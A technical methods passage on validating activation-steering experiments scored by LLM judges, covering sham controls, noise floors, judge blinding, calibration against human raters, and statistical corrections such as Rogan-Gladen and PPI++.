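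The version closest to the expected effect then serves as the positive control, a known change that the judge must detect before anyone interprets a null result. Strongly steered answers are a common choice, but a judge can detect that large a change and still miss small ones. To test the generation of answers as well, the experimenter can add a second positive control by instructing the unsteered model to be slightly more cautious and counting the extra qualifications. If the judge misses an increase of 5 points in this second control, an unchanged score under steering can't rule out an effect of that size.

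## Running sham interventions to find the noise floor

Unlike a positive control, which tests whether the judge detects a known change, a sham control tests whether the scores also change when the experimenter leaves out the part of the intervention that is supposed to change behaviour. In the hedging study, that part is the direction the experimenter computed by comparing hedged and unhedged texts. A sham uses another direction, or none, and keeps the same prompts, layer, strength, decoding settings and judge.

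The sham should also have the same chance of scoring high by luck as the real vector. Robertson and colleagues tried 50 combinations of layer and coefficient for each trait. If none of the combinations had an effect and each average contained 1 point of independent noise, the best one would still score about 2.2 points above zero. A random vector tested at only one setting doesn't get this advantage. The experimenter can either repeat the whole search for every sham, or choose the real vector's setting on one set of prompts and run the comparison on another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, fixed each vector's layer and coefficient first and then compared it with shams on held-out questions.

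### Why the unsteered model is a poor baseline

Steering can change one early word of a greedily decoded answer, and with it everything that follows. Almost any added vector can do this, so an answer's hedging score may rise even when the vector has nothing to do with hedging.

Repeating the greedy unsteered run doesn't reveal this variation. In the invented study, the scores from two such runs would differ only by judge noise, and their averages over 100 prompts would usually be within 1.7 points of each other. The averages for two sets of differently worded answers would usually be within 2.8 points. An experimenter who took 1.7 as the noise floor would count a 2-point difference as an effect of the vector when rewording alone could have produced it.

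These chance differences average out over enough prompts, but a disturbance can also push most answers the same way. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, where they steered the stories of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. They trained a classifier to predict from the model's activations whether the next event would change a relationship between characters, and used the classifier's direction as the steering vector. Another model, GPT-6 Sol, then listed the events in each finished story and labelled the social ones. At each of six steering strengths, the researchers used the same 100 random seeds to generate 100 stories without steering, 100 steered towards social events, 100 steered away from them, and 100 steered with a random vector of the same length.

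The table gives the percentage-point change in the average share of social events compared with no steering. Jung and colleagues report the random vector's effect directly for the two highest strengths, and the other four values follow from their comparisons.

| Strength | Steered towards | Steered away | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +1.6 |
| 2 | +1.6 | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| 4 | +5.9 | −5.6 | −2.8 |
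| 8 | +3.6 | −13.7 | −3.1 |
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random vector lowered the share by 6.58 points at strength 16 (95% interval −11.16 to −1.92) and by 7.81 points at strength 32 (−12.85 to −2.66). Both intervals exclude zero. The effect was larger at the higher strength, so a sham run at low strength would have underestimated the noise floor for a vector applied at high strength.

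The choice of baseline changes the conclusions. Compared with no steering, the vector at strength 16 seems better at removing social events (−24.4) than at adding them (+17.1). Compared with the random vector, it is better at adding them (+23.7 against −17.8). At strength 8, steering towards social events had no clear effect compared with no steering (+3.6), but a statistically significant one compared with the random vector (+6.7).

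Random vectors can shift scores even when the model writes no text. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) steered 25 language models while they graded English essays, and calculated each grade as a probability-weighted mean from the model's token probabilities. This method involves no sampling, and no changed word can affect later ones. Random vectors still lowered the grade by an average of 0.101 points, on scales that ended at 5 or 6. The same test used vectors for the rubric criterion that an essay violated, after removing each vector's overlap with the vector for another criterion. These raised the grade by 0.093 points compared with no steering, but by 0.194 points compared with the random vectors, so a comparison with the unsteered baseline alone would have missed about half of the effect.

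### Four shams in order of strictness

Each sham in this table shares more with the real intervention than the one above it, so if the real intervention's effect clearly exceeds the sham's, you can rule out one more explanation.

| Sham | What it adds to the comparison | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Second unsteered run | Nothing | Noise in generation and scoring |
| Steering code with a zero vector | The software | Side effects of the code |
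| Random directions of equal size | A disturbance | Any push of that size would do the same |
| Vectors for unrelated traits | A meaningful change | Any change of style would do the same |

**A second unsteered run** is the null arm described earlier. It is worth doing even with fixed seeds, because the outputs can still differ. Jung and colleagues generated their unsteered stories afresh for each strength, with the same 100 seeds. The stories averaged 1,218 tokens in the run for strength 1, 1,206 for strength 2 and 1,202 for strength 4, so at least some of them must have differed between runs even though none were steered. Small numerical differences between runs are a likely cause.

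**A zero vector** adds nothing to the activations but still runs them through the steering code, so it tests whether the code itself changes the answers. The code might do this by converting the activations to a less precise number format, switching off an optimised routine or applying a different chat template. With greedy decoding on the same machine, the answers should match unsteered answers word for word. Twenty prompts are usually enough to find a mistake, and the judge isn't needed because the text can be compared directly.

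To make **a random direction**, the experimenter draws one number from a normal distribution for each number in the activation, then rescales the result to the length of the real vector. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the random vector is almost always nearly perpendicular to the real one. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For random directions in this model, the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or about 0.016. If the real vector clearly outperforms many random ones, its effect depends on its direction as well as its length.

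Results for random directions vary between studies. In Raj's experiments on four models and seven behaviours, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, while random directions averaged close to zero. But Raj steered both towards and away from each behaviour and counted movement in the intended direction as positive. A disturbance that always raised a behaviour would count as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, so its effects would largely cancel out in this average.

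Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, tested a single vector meant to reduce sycophancy in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. On average, 320 random directions produced 26.5% of that vector's effect. Both studies measured the model's choice between given answers, not judge scores, so neither gives a noise floor for studies that use a rubric judge.

**A vector for an unrelated trait** is a stricter sham because it changes the answers in a coherent way. For the hedging study, the experimenter could build vectors for humour and formality from the same number of text pairs as the hedging vector. If the formality vector raises the hedging score as much as the hedging vector does, the hedging vector may only be making the answers more formal, or the judge may be scoring formality as hedging.

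Huang and colleagues used this control on essays they had deliberately worsened on one criterion, such as grammar. They steered the grading model with the vector for that criterion or for a different one, such as vocabulary. The matching vector raised the grade by 0.0074 points more than the mismatched one, a difference of 1.74% of the matching vector's effect. Almost all of the effect was therefore not specific to the criterion. A comparison with random directions alone could have missed this and suggested, for example, that the grammar vector controls how the model grades grammar.

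The other trait has to be unrelated. Politeness would be a poor choice for the hedging study, because polite answers often contain more qualifications. Subtracting the effect of a politeness vector would remove part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

### Shams that contain some of the active ingredient

Shuffling the labels gives a sham that lies between a random direction and a vector for another trait. The experimenter swaps the hedged and unhedged texts in each pair that produced the real vector with probability one half, then averages the differences again. The texts and the method stay the same, but the labels are no longer consistent.

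Luo and colleagues compared their vector, which had an effect of 4.23 on the model's preference between two answers, with 320 label-shuffled directions. They also drew 320 directions from the eight dimensions along which the activations varied most:

| Type of sham | Effect that 5% of shams exceeded | Shams at least as effective as the real vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
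| Random directions within the eight main dimensions | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Label-shuffled directions | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The label-shuffled floor is high because many of the shuffled vectors resemble the real one. Swapping the labels in half the pairs cancels most of the average difference but rarely all of it, and scaling the remainder back up to full strength amplifies whatever is left of the trait. Of the shuffled vectors, 25.3% had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that matched or beat it all had cosines above 0.80. Others pointed in almost the opposite direction.

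Luo and colleagues argue that the test is still valid despite the resemblance, but that a failure should be interpreted differently, because a real vector that can't beat its label-shuffled versions may still have an effect specific to the trait. They recommend reporting the cosines alongside the result, which takes one line of linear algebra and no extra generation.

### Steering the opposite way

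Reversing the vector is an easy additional check. If the vector controls the trait, adding it and subtracting it should move the score in opposite directions. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol score open-ended answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores averaged 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering, as expected. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. An experimenter who had tried only the positive direction could easily have reported that increase of 0.22 points, or 5.5 on a scale of 100, as a success.

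Raj ran the random-direction controls only on the multiple-choice questions, so we can't tell whether random vectors would also have raised the hallucination score. The reversed vector can't replace these controls. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the real vector and its reverse had effects of +4.23 and −3.90. Their average of +0.17 suggests almost no general shift, but the random directions averaged +1.12.

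### What "equal size" should mean

Most studies give the sham vector the same length as the real one, which is simple but doesn't guarantee that both disturb the model equally. In a pilot with Gemma, Jung and colleagues found that all 30 stories steered in either direction with the classifier's vector at strengths 16 and 32 broke down into degenerate text. None of the stories steered with a random vector of the same length did, so they can't provide the noise floor for the classifier's vector.

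Another option is to match vectors by spread, the standard deviation of the model's normal activations along a given direction. Jung and colleagues set the strength of the real vector this way. In OLMo, the spread along the social direction was 1.69, so strength 16 meant a vector of length 16 × 1.69 ≈ 27. They gave the random vector the same length without measuring the spread along its own direction.

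Matching the sham vector to the real one by spread instead of length can change the floor considerably. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 2 along the hedging direction and 0.5 along a random one. A vector of length 8 moves the activations by 4 standard deviations along the hedging direction but by 16 along the random one, far outside their normal range. Matching by spread would shorten the random vector to 4 × 0.5 = 2, which would probably disturb the model less and give a lower floor that the real vector could clear more easily. If the spread were larger along the random direction, matching by spread would lengthen the sham vector and probably raise the floor. The experimenter should therefore choose the rule before seeing any scores.

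A third rule matches the effect on the model's output. The experimenter measures how much each vector changes the next-token probabilities on prompts unrelated to the trait, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Then the experimenter adjusts each sham's coefficient until its divergence matches the real vector's. For small interventions, Luo and colleagues give the approximation

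KL divergence ≈ ½ × c² × vᵀFv

where c is the coefficient, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and F is a matrix that describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to a push in each direction. If vᵀFv is 0.09 for the hedging direction and 0.01 for a random one, the random vector needs a coefficient three times as large to change the output equally.

Luo and colleagues matched all the shams in their comparison this way. Raj used KL matching for one of three types of sham. This matching used 48 prompts from the other six behaviours and a tolerance of 10%, and it reached the target in 94.7% of attempts. The match holds only for the kind of prompts used to make it, but matching KL comes closer to equalising the disturbance than matching length does.

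Size also matters in *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025), which rotates activations within a plane instead of adding a vector. As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations within a random plane. This had little or no effect on how often five of the six models refused requests, which suggests that the plane chosen for refusal matters. But rotation changes only the part of an activation that lies inside the plane, and for a random plane that part is very small. With 4,096 numbers per activation, it typically has √(2/4,096), or about 2.2%, of the total length. Vu and Nguyen built the real plane from directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts, so it probably contains more of each activation. The random rotation may have had so little effect partly because it was a much smaller intervention.

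### How many random directions

The experimenter can turn the comparison with k random directions into a permutation p-value. For a test of whether the real vector raises the score,

p = (1 + number of random directions with an effect at least as large) / (k + 1)

If the real vector were no different from the k random ones, each of the k + 1 vectors would be equally likely to have the largest effect. The real vector would then come first by chance with probability 1/(k + 1), so the p-value can't be smaller than that. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 random vectors, because 1/20 = 0.05. With 12, as in a steering study on empathy, the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or about 0.077. Doubling the p-value to allow for effects in either direction raises the number of random vectors needed to 39.

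Testing several hypotheses further raises the number of sham directions needed. Luo and colleagues began with 100 directions of each of their three types and required a corrected p-value below 0.01. Their correction multiplied the smallest of three p-values by 3, so the lowest possible corrected value was 3/101, or 0.030, and no vector could have passed. With 320 directions, the lowest possible value fell to 3/321, or 0.009.

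In the hedging study, suppose the experimenter steers the model with 19 random directions on the same 100 prompts. Compared with the unsteered answers, these directions change the average score by between −1.6 and +2.9 points, with a mean of +0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2. The real vector's effect was +1, and seven of the random directions have an effect at least that large, so p = (1 + 7) / 20 = 0.40. The real vector would have needed an effect above +2.9 to reach p = 0.05.

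Most of the spread among the 19 directions is ordinary noise. Generation noise of 8 points and judge noise of 6 points give each sham's average an error of √((64 + 36) / 100) = 1.0 point. If the standard deviation of these averages were well above 1.0, it would indicate that some random directions affect the score more than others.

The shams also make the estimate of the effect more precise, because they provide a baseline of 19 answers per prompt instead of one. The real vector scores 0.4 points above the average sham. If the random vectors have no effects of their own, this difference has a standard error of 1.14 points, compared with 1.5 for the difference from the unsteered answers. The shams require 1,900 extra answers, each of which must be scored. Running them on 25 prompts each would require fewer, but their averages would be twice as noisy. This would widen their spread and make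 the real vector look less exceptional than it is.

One random direction isn't enough to estimate the noise floor. In this example, we could have picked the one that lowered the score by 1.6 points or the one that raised it by 2.9. Generating more answers with it would only measure that one direction more precisely. The intervals that Jung and colleagues give for their random vector likewise cover the variation between stories but not between directions. A different random vector might have lowered the share of social events by 15 points or raised it. The researchers call one direction a limited control.

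For large effects, the choice of random direction may hardly matter. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors of matched length as baselines. In the original answer format, the standardised steering effect ranged only from 4.84 to 5.06, depending on which vector it was compared with. In a reversed format, where the effect averaged zero, it ranged from −0.17 to +0.18, so using only one random vector could have produced an apparent small effect in either direction. A study therefore needs many shams most when the effect it is testing for is small.

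### Blinding the judge and shuffling the arms

The judge should not be able to tell which answers come from which arm. Even if it scores one answer per call, the prompt can reveal the condition by including a file name such as "hedging_plus_017" or mentioning that the text comes from a steering experiment. Raj hid both the model's name and the steering condition from the judge. Jung and colleagues withheld the condition, strength and seed, and randomised the task identifiers.

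Strong steering can leave traces, such as repeated phrases, that are visible to the judge even when labels are removed. Random vectors of matched strength help if they leave similar traces, because the noise floor then includes the effect of damaged text on the judge's scores.

As with the null arm, the judge should score the answers from all arms in a single session and in shuffled order. If the experimenter adds shams weeks after scoring the real vector's answers, an update to the judge in between could affect the comparison, so the experimenter should score the original answers again together with the shams.

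The arms also need the same rules for discarding answers. If the experimenter drops broken answers only from the steered arm, the remaining ones may be those that the vector barely affected. Jung and colleagues kept every story and scored those without any events zero. Raj compared answers in sets of three (negative, no and positive steering) and removed the whole set if any answer failed to end within the token limit, which happened in 12 of 288 sets.

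Even with these precautions, a change in a sham's score doesn't show whether the judge reacted to irrelevant rewording or the random vector really changed the behaviour. The stories scored as having fewer social events may really have had fewer. If the judge reacted to rewording, the experimenter needs a better rubric or judge. If the behaviour changed, the judge is working, and the intervention has a side effect that any vector of that size might share. To tell these cases apart, people have to read and rate some of the sham answers as well as the steered ones.

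## Calibrating the judge against human raters

Even with sham controls, an experimenter may not know whether a score moved because the behaviour changed or because the judge reacted to irrelevant wording. Human raters who score the same answers can settle this if they can detect a small change themselves. Their ratings also show how the judge responds to the study's own answers, whereas a graded test set measures the response slope λ only on edited answers.

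### Choosing what the raters read

For each chosen prompt, the raters should score answers from all three arms (unsteered, steered and sham), so that differences between prompts cancel as they do in the main study. If the raters scored only unsteered answers, the experimenter would not learn how the judge reacts to the side effects of steering.

Using many prompts is better than collecting many answers to a few prompts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that a steering vector's effect depends on how it interacts with the other concepts in each input's activations. On their account, the same vector can work well on one input and badly on another, and nobody can fully predict which, so ten prompts could easily be unrepresentative.

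The sample should also cover the judge's whole score range, because λ may vary along the scale. Suppose the unsteered answers score below 20 on 500 prompts and above 80 on 50. A random sample of 55 prompts would include about five from the high group. The experimenter can instead take 25 from each group, but then each sampled low-scoring prompt represents 20 prompts and each high-scoring one represents 2. Averages have to use these weights, or they will greatly overstate how hedged the study's answers are. Picking only answers that the judge scored far apart, as in the persona-vector check described at the start, leaves out the small differences that matter here.

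Raters shouldn't know which arm an answer comes from, what score the judge gave it or what result the experimenter expects. They should use the same rubric and anchors as the judge and see the answers in random order. If each rater scores every version of an answer, a generous rater raises all the arms equally, so the differences between arms don't change. The experimenter should keep versions of the same answer well apart in the sequence, so that raters don't repeat a score they remember.

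### Measuring agreement between raters first

An experimenter can't expect a judge to agree with people more closely than people agree with each other, and so should measure human agreement before comparing the judge with it. Chen and colleagues had all three annotators label every pair, whereas many projects use the third only to settle disputes. A third annotator who sees only the disputed pairs can't catch cases where the first two agreed on the wrong label. On average, two annotators agreed on 85.2% of the pairs. Fleiss' κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.776. The researchers had set a minimum of 75% agreement in advance and dropped two kinds of neutral edit that fell below it, at 68.9% and 40.4%.

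For scores from 0 to 100, the correlation between raters gives a similar ceiling. If any two raters correlate at r and their errors are independent, the average of k raters has a reliability of

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual raters is r = 0.5, the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A judge that scored every answer perfectly would correlate with that average at only √0.75 = 0.87. If the real judge reaches 0.60, its correlation with error-free ratings would be about 0.60 / 0.87 = 0.69. Readers who aren't told the reliability of the human average might blame the judge for noise in the ratings.

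Low agreement can also mean that the raters understand the rubric differently. One kind of edit, which Chen and colleagues dropped, lengthened a sentence by adding a description of something in it. In a batch of 46 such sentences, one annotator thought that 32 of the additions changed the claim, while the other two almost never thought so. That annotator had agreed with the others on 87.7% of the main batch, so carelessness was not the cause. The instructions didn't cover whether describing something more precisely makes a claim stronger.

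In the hedging study, raters might disagree in the same way about whether "typically" qualifies a claim. Averaging over more raters would hide this disagreement without resolving it. The experimenter should decide whether the word counts, add that decision to the rubric for both the raters and the judge, and measure agreement again on new answers.

### A positive control for the raters

If the raters find no difference between steered and unsteered answers, the behaviour may not have changed, or the change may be too small for people to see. Human raters, like the judge, have a response slope. The experimenter can measure it by mixing versions from the graded test set with the real answers and having the raters score them all without knowing which are which.

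Suppose, for illustration, that a single human rating has 12 points of noise. Averaging three raters reduces this to 12 / √3 = 6.9 points. If the raters score 50 original answers and a version of each with 5 points more hedging, the average difference has a standard error of 6.9 × √2 / √50 = 1.4 points. The difference would be significant about 19 times in 20 if the raters' scores reflect the full 5 points, but less than half the time if they reflect only half of it. In the second case, their ratings of the steered answers could not rule out a 5-point effect.

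People may miss small changes even when they compare two texts directly. For 10 of the 58 hedge removals, most of Chen and colleagues' annotators did not report a stronger claim, although some of those edits may not have strengthened the claim. Scoring whole answers one at a time is harder than comparing two sentences, and a human panel can fail as a measure, as one did in the steering study on empathy.

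If the raters miss the positive control, a more detailed task may help. They could mark each factual claim as qualified or not, rather than give an overall impression from 0 to 100, and the experimenter could calculate the percentage of claims that are qualified. This takes longer, but it directs the raters' attention to the qualifying words.

### What agreement on broad categories shows

Researchers often validate a judge on categories that are easy to tell apart, such as refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, removed the part of a steering vector that makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. To check whether the repaired vector made the model overcautious, they used a judge to count how often the model refused harmless requests, with 250 prompts from XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals, and 100 from Alpaca, a set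 of ordinary instructions.

If people read the 250 XSTest answers and agreed with nearly all of the judge's labels, that would be good evidence that the judge can measure the refusal rate accurately, including small changes in it. A judge that mislabels 1% of refusals and 1% of other answers has λ = 0.99 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.98. Li and Kasneci also had a judge score the behaviours they were steering, such as power-seeking, but agreement about refusals wouldn't show that a judge can detect slightly more power-seeking in an answer.

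Even for refusals, the overall percentage agreement can be misleading. If the model refuses only 10 of 250 requests, a judge that never reports a refusal agrees with people on 240 of them (96%) but has a λ of 0. The experimenter should therefore report the true-positive and true-negative rates separately.

Accuracy on three classes has a similar limitation. Suppose a judge sorts answers into unhedged, partly hedged and heavily hedged, and people agree with 95% of its choices. If steering raises an answer's hedging from 40 to 45, the answer is partly hedged before and after. A judge that didn't detect the change would still classify both versions correctly. Measuring the judge's resolution requires pairs of texts that differ by about as much as the expected effect.

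### Labels that can be predicted from surface form

Another common argument for a judge is that it agrees with the labels in a public dataset. Many of these datasets contain pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. Chen and colleagues tested how accurately simple predictors could pick the answer labelled better without judging quality. They trained the predictors on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters, then tested them on new pairs. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

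| Dataset | Source of the labels | Correct from surface features |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4% |

The paper's abstract gives the range of 55% to 67% for five datasets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, contains ratings of single answers and has no result for pairs. The predictors also had some access to content, since short strings of characters can reveal some words.

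The figures make agreement with these labels hard to interpret. Suppose a judge agrees with 75% of the MT-Bench votes, 25 percentage points better than guessing. It could get 17.4 of those points from surface features alone. The judge may have assessed the answers properly, but we can't tell from the agreement figure. The result also doesn't prove that the votes are bad, because people may genuinely prefer longer or better-formatted answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

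Controlling for one feature can still leave a benchmark biased. Chen and colleagues report that RewardBench's designers tried not to reward a preference for long answers. In the published data, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of pairs, so the benchmark rewards a preference for short answers instead. RM-Bench came closest to chance because its designers wrote every answer in three styles and compared them in all combinations.

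If steered answers are both longer and more hedged, a judge that scores length will agree with the human raters about which arm is more hedged. The calibration sample should therefore include pairs in which the shorter answer is more hedged. The experimenter can also check how well length alone predicts the human ratings. If length predicts them almost as well as the judge does, agreement between the judge and the raters is weak evidence that the judge measures hedging.

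The most misleading choice would be to label every steered answer "hedged" and every unsteered one "not hedged", then report how well the judge separates them. Agreement could then be high even if the judge detected only a trace of steering, such as a repeated phrase, and not hedging. Chen and colleagues audited a dataset that some of them had built, in which each text's label depended on how the text had been generated. Predictors that used only surface features reproduced 99.6% of the labels.

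### Correcting a yes/no judge

Once people have labelled a sample of answers, the experimenter can estimate the judge's error rates and correct its results. As explained earlier, a judge with a true-positive rate TP and a true-negative rate TN passes a share (TP + TN − 1) × p + (1 − TN) of the answers, where p is the share that are really good. Solving for p gives

true rate = (observed rate + TN − 1) / (TP + TN − 1)

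Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language models and illustrates it with a judge that has TP = 0.9 and TN = 0.7. If this judge passes 50% of the answers, the true rate is (0.5 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. The uncorrected figure is too high because the judge wrongly accepts more answers than it wrongly rejects. When more than 75% of the answers are good, the reverse is true and the uncorrected figure is too low.

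The correction has a cost, since TP and TN are themselves estimates. The paper gives the approximate variance of the corrected rate as

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × TN(1 − TN)/m₀ + p² × TP(1 − TP)/m₁] / (TP + TN − 1)²

Here q is the observed rate, n is the number of answers the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people labelled. More judge calls shrink only the first term. In the example, with 100 labelled answers of each kind and unlimited judge calls, the 95% interval around 33% is still about ±10.5 percentage points. Labelling 150 bad answers and 50 good ones would reduce it to about ±9.4, because most of the uncertainty comes from TN.

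If the experimenter instead ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers, the interval would be about ±6.5 points. According to the paper, when TP and TN are equal, the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels alone only if both exceed about 0.85, and even that is enough only when about half of the answers are good. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the task is easier.

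### Correcting a score from 0 to 100

The continuous version of the correction uses a straight line. The experimenter plots the judge's score for each answer against the average human score and fits

judge score = a + λ × human score

The true average is then (average judge score − a) / λ. For a yes/no judge, a is 1 − TN and λ is TP + TN − 1, which gives the formula above.

Each arm needs its own calibration line. In the hedging study, suppose the calibration sample gives a = 10 and λ = 0.6 for unsteered answers, but a = 8 and λ = 0.6 for steered ones. The judge's average is 28 for unsteered answers and 29 for steered ones, a difference of +1. The corrected averages are (28 − 10) / 0.6 = 30 and (29 − 8) / 0.6 = 35, so the real change is 5 points. Using the unsteered line for both arms would give a steered average of (29 − 10) / 0.6 = 31.7 and a change of only 1.7 points.

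Noise in the human ratings makes the line too flat. If the human averages have a reliability of 0.75, a true slope of 0.6 will appear as 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. Dividing by 0.45 instead of 0.6 makes the corrected effect a third too large. The graded test set avoids this because the experimenter knows the size of each step. Dividing by the slope scales the effect and its standard error by the same factor, so the correction can't make an undetectable effect detectable.

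### Combining many judge scores with a few human ratings

Prediction-powered inference combines the judge's scores with human ratings without assuming a linear relationship between them. In its simplest form, the experimenter averages the judge's scores over all the answers, then corrects for the judge's average error by adding the average amount by which human scores exceed the judge's on a random subset.

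A newer version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* writes it as

estimate = human average on rated texts + w × (judge average on all texts − judge average on rated texts)

The method sets the weight w to make the estimate as precise as possible. Setting w to 1 gives the simple form. If the judge's scores are unrelated to the human scores, w is close to 0 and the estimate is close to the human average, so a poor judge does little harm to the estimate.

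Suppose the experimenter extends the hedging study to 1,000 prompts and the judge's average difference is again +1. The differences have a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, so the 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.1 to 1.9. Three people then rate both answers to 100 of these prompts, chosen at random. On those 100 prompts, their average difference is +4.2 and the judge's is +1.6. The human differences also have a standard deviation of 15 and correlate with the judge's at 0.4, so the best weight is 0.4. The estimate is 4.2 + 0.4 × (1.0 − 1.6) = 4.0 points.

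| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 prompts | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| People alone, 100 prompts | 4.2 | 1.50 | 1.3 to 7.1 |
| Simple combination (w = 1) | 3.6 | 1.63 | 0.4 to 6.8 |
| PPI++ (w = 0.4) | 4.0 | 1.39 | 1.2 to 6.7 |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval is centred on the wrong value if the human ratings are right. The simple combination is less precise than the human ratings alone, because giving the judge's scores full weight adds more noise than information. PPI++ is only slightly more precise than the human ratings alone, with a gain about equal to rating 17 more prompts. If the correlation between judge and human ratings had been 0.9, the gain would have been equal to rating 269 more.

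The relevant correlation is between the human and judge *differences*. A judge that ranks very different answers well may correlate strongly with people on single scores but weakly on differences, because the differences in a steering study are small and mostly noise. The experimenter should calculate the correlation on differences from the calibration sample before counting on any savings.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the rated texts to resemble the rest. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the simple form is biased when the share of good answers differs between the calibration set and the study, but the formula based on TP and TN still works if the judge's error rates stay the same. A steering study can avoid this bias by drawing the rated texts at random from its own answers or by using the sampling weights described above.

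None of these methods corrects the raters. If people register only half of a real change, so will the corrected estimate.

### Checking each arm separately

In Schultzberg's worked example, described earlier, a judge with λ = 0.85 is three percentage points less likely to pass good answers from the treated arm, which turns a real gain of 2.0 points into 0.85 × 2.0 − 0.65 × 3.0 = −0.25. The table follows the example through the correction:

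| | Control | Treated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 63.0% | 65.0% | +2.0 |
| Judged pass rate | 58.55% | 58.30% | −0.25 |
| Corrected with the control arm's error rates | 63.0% | 62.7% | −0.3 |
| Corrected with each arm's own error rates | 63.0% | 65.0% | +2.0 |

Using the control arm's error rates for both arms makes the result slightly worse, because the correction divides the wrong difference by 0.85. The experimenter can't detect the problem with labels from only one arm. If the experimenter knows only that the error rates differ by at most three points between arms, an observed change of −0.25 means the real change could be anywhere between (−0.25 − 3) / 0.85 = −3.8 and (−0.25 + 3) / 0.85 = +3.2 points.

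Measuring such a difference takes many labels. With 200 good answers labelled in each arm, the estimated difference in TP has a 95% interval of about ±6 points. To reduce its standard error to 1 point, people would have to label more than 3,000 answers per arm to get about 2,000 good ones. A small calibration sample that shows no significant difference between the arms is therefore weak evidence that the judge's error rates are the same in both.

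*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found the same failure in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers, and a judge marked the answers right or wrong. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
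|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge's λ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, which is barely better than guessing. The shared correction more than doubled the error in the raw difference, from 17.5 to 37.8 points, and still gave an interval that excluded zero. Separate corrections avoided a confident mistake, but their interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the size of the difference. Doubling the number of labels narrowed its interval, but the whole interval was still above the true value. The results with a second judge followed the same pattern.

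On mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate (+0.3 points), the judge's λ was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other. The interval for the difference between the slopes included zero, so a routine check for a difference would have passed. Yet Gemma came out 4.6 points behind on the raw verdicts and 8.9 points behind after the shared correction. Both intervals excluded zero. With PPI++, the estimated difference was −0.9 points, with an interval from −8.4 to +5.9.

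A model with a steering vector and the same model without one are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so the judge's errors may differ less between the arms. But the effect is usually smaller too, and a shift of one or two points is enough to hide or reverse it.

In a paired study, the experimenter can test for a discrepancy directly by subtracting the judge's difference from the human difference on each rated prompt. In the example with 1,000 prompts, the average discrepancy on the 100 rated prompts is 4.2 − 1.6 = 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to +5.8. This suggests that the judge understates the effect but doesn't establish it, because the interval includes zero. Rating 400 prompts would halve the width of the interval.

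## Checking the result with a second judge or another measure

Having people rate 400 prompts is expensive, but a second judge can score every answer cheaply. Suppose a judge from another company scores the 200 answers in the hedging study and finds an average difference of +6, while the first judge found +1. Both judges scored the same texts, so generation noise can't explain the 5-point gap. If each judge's noise has a standard deviation of 6 points, the gap has a standard error of √(4 × 36 / 100) = 1.2 points, so judge noise alone would rarely produce a gap above 2.4. The rest must come from a difference between the judges in slope λ or shift b.

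The gap between the judges doesn't show which is closer to the truth. The first judge may give most answers a 0, which leaves little room to register a change, or the second may count "typically" as a qualification when the first does not. One of them may be scoring the length of the answers. Reading the 20 answers on which they disagree most will often show why.

Agreement between the judges is harder to interpret. If both report a change of +1, the vector may have a small effect, or it may have a larger effect that both judges understate because each has a slope of 0.2. Both judges' scores may also be shifted in the same direction.

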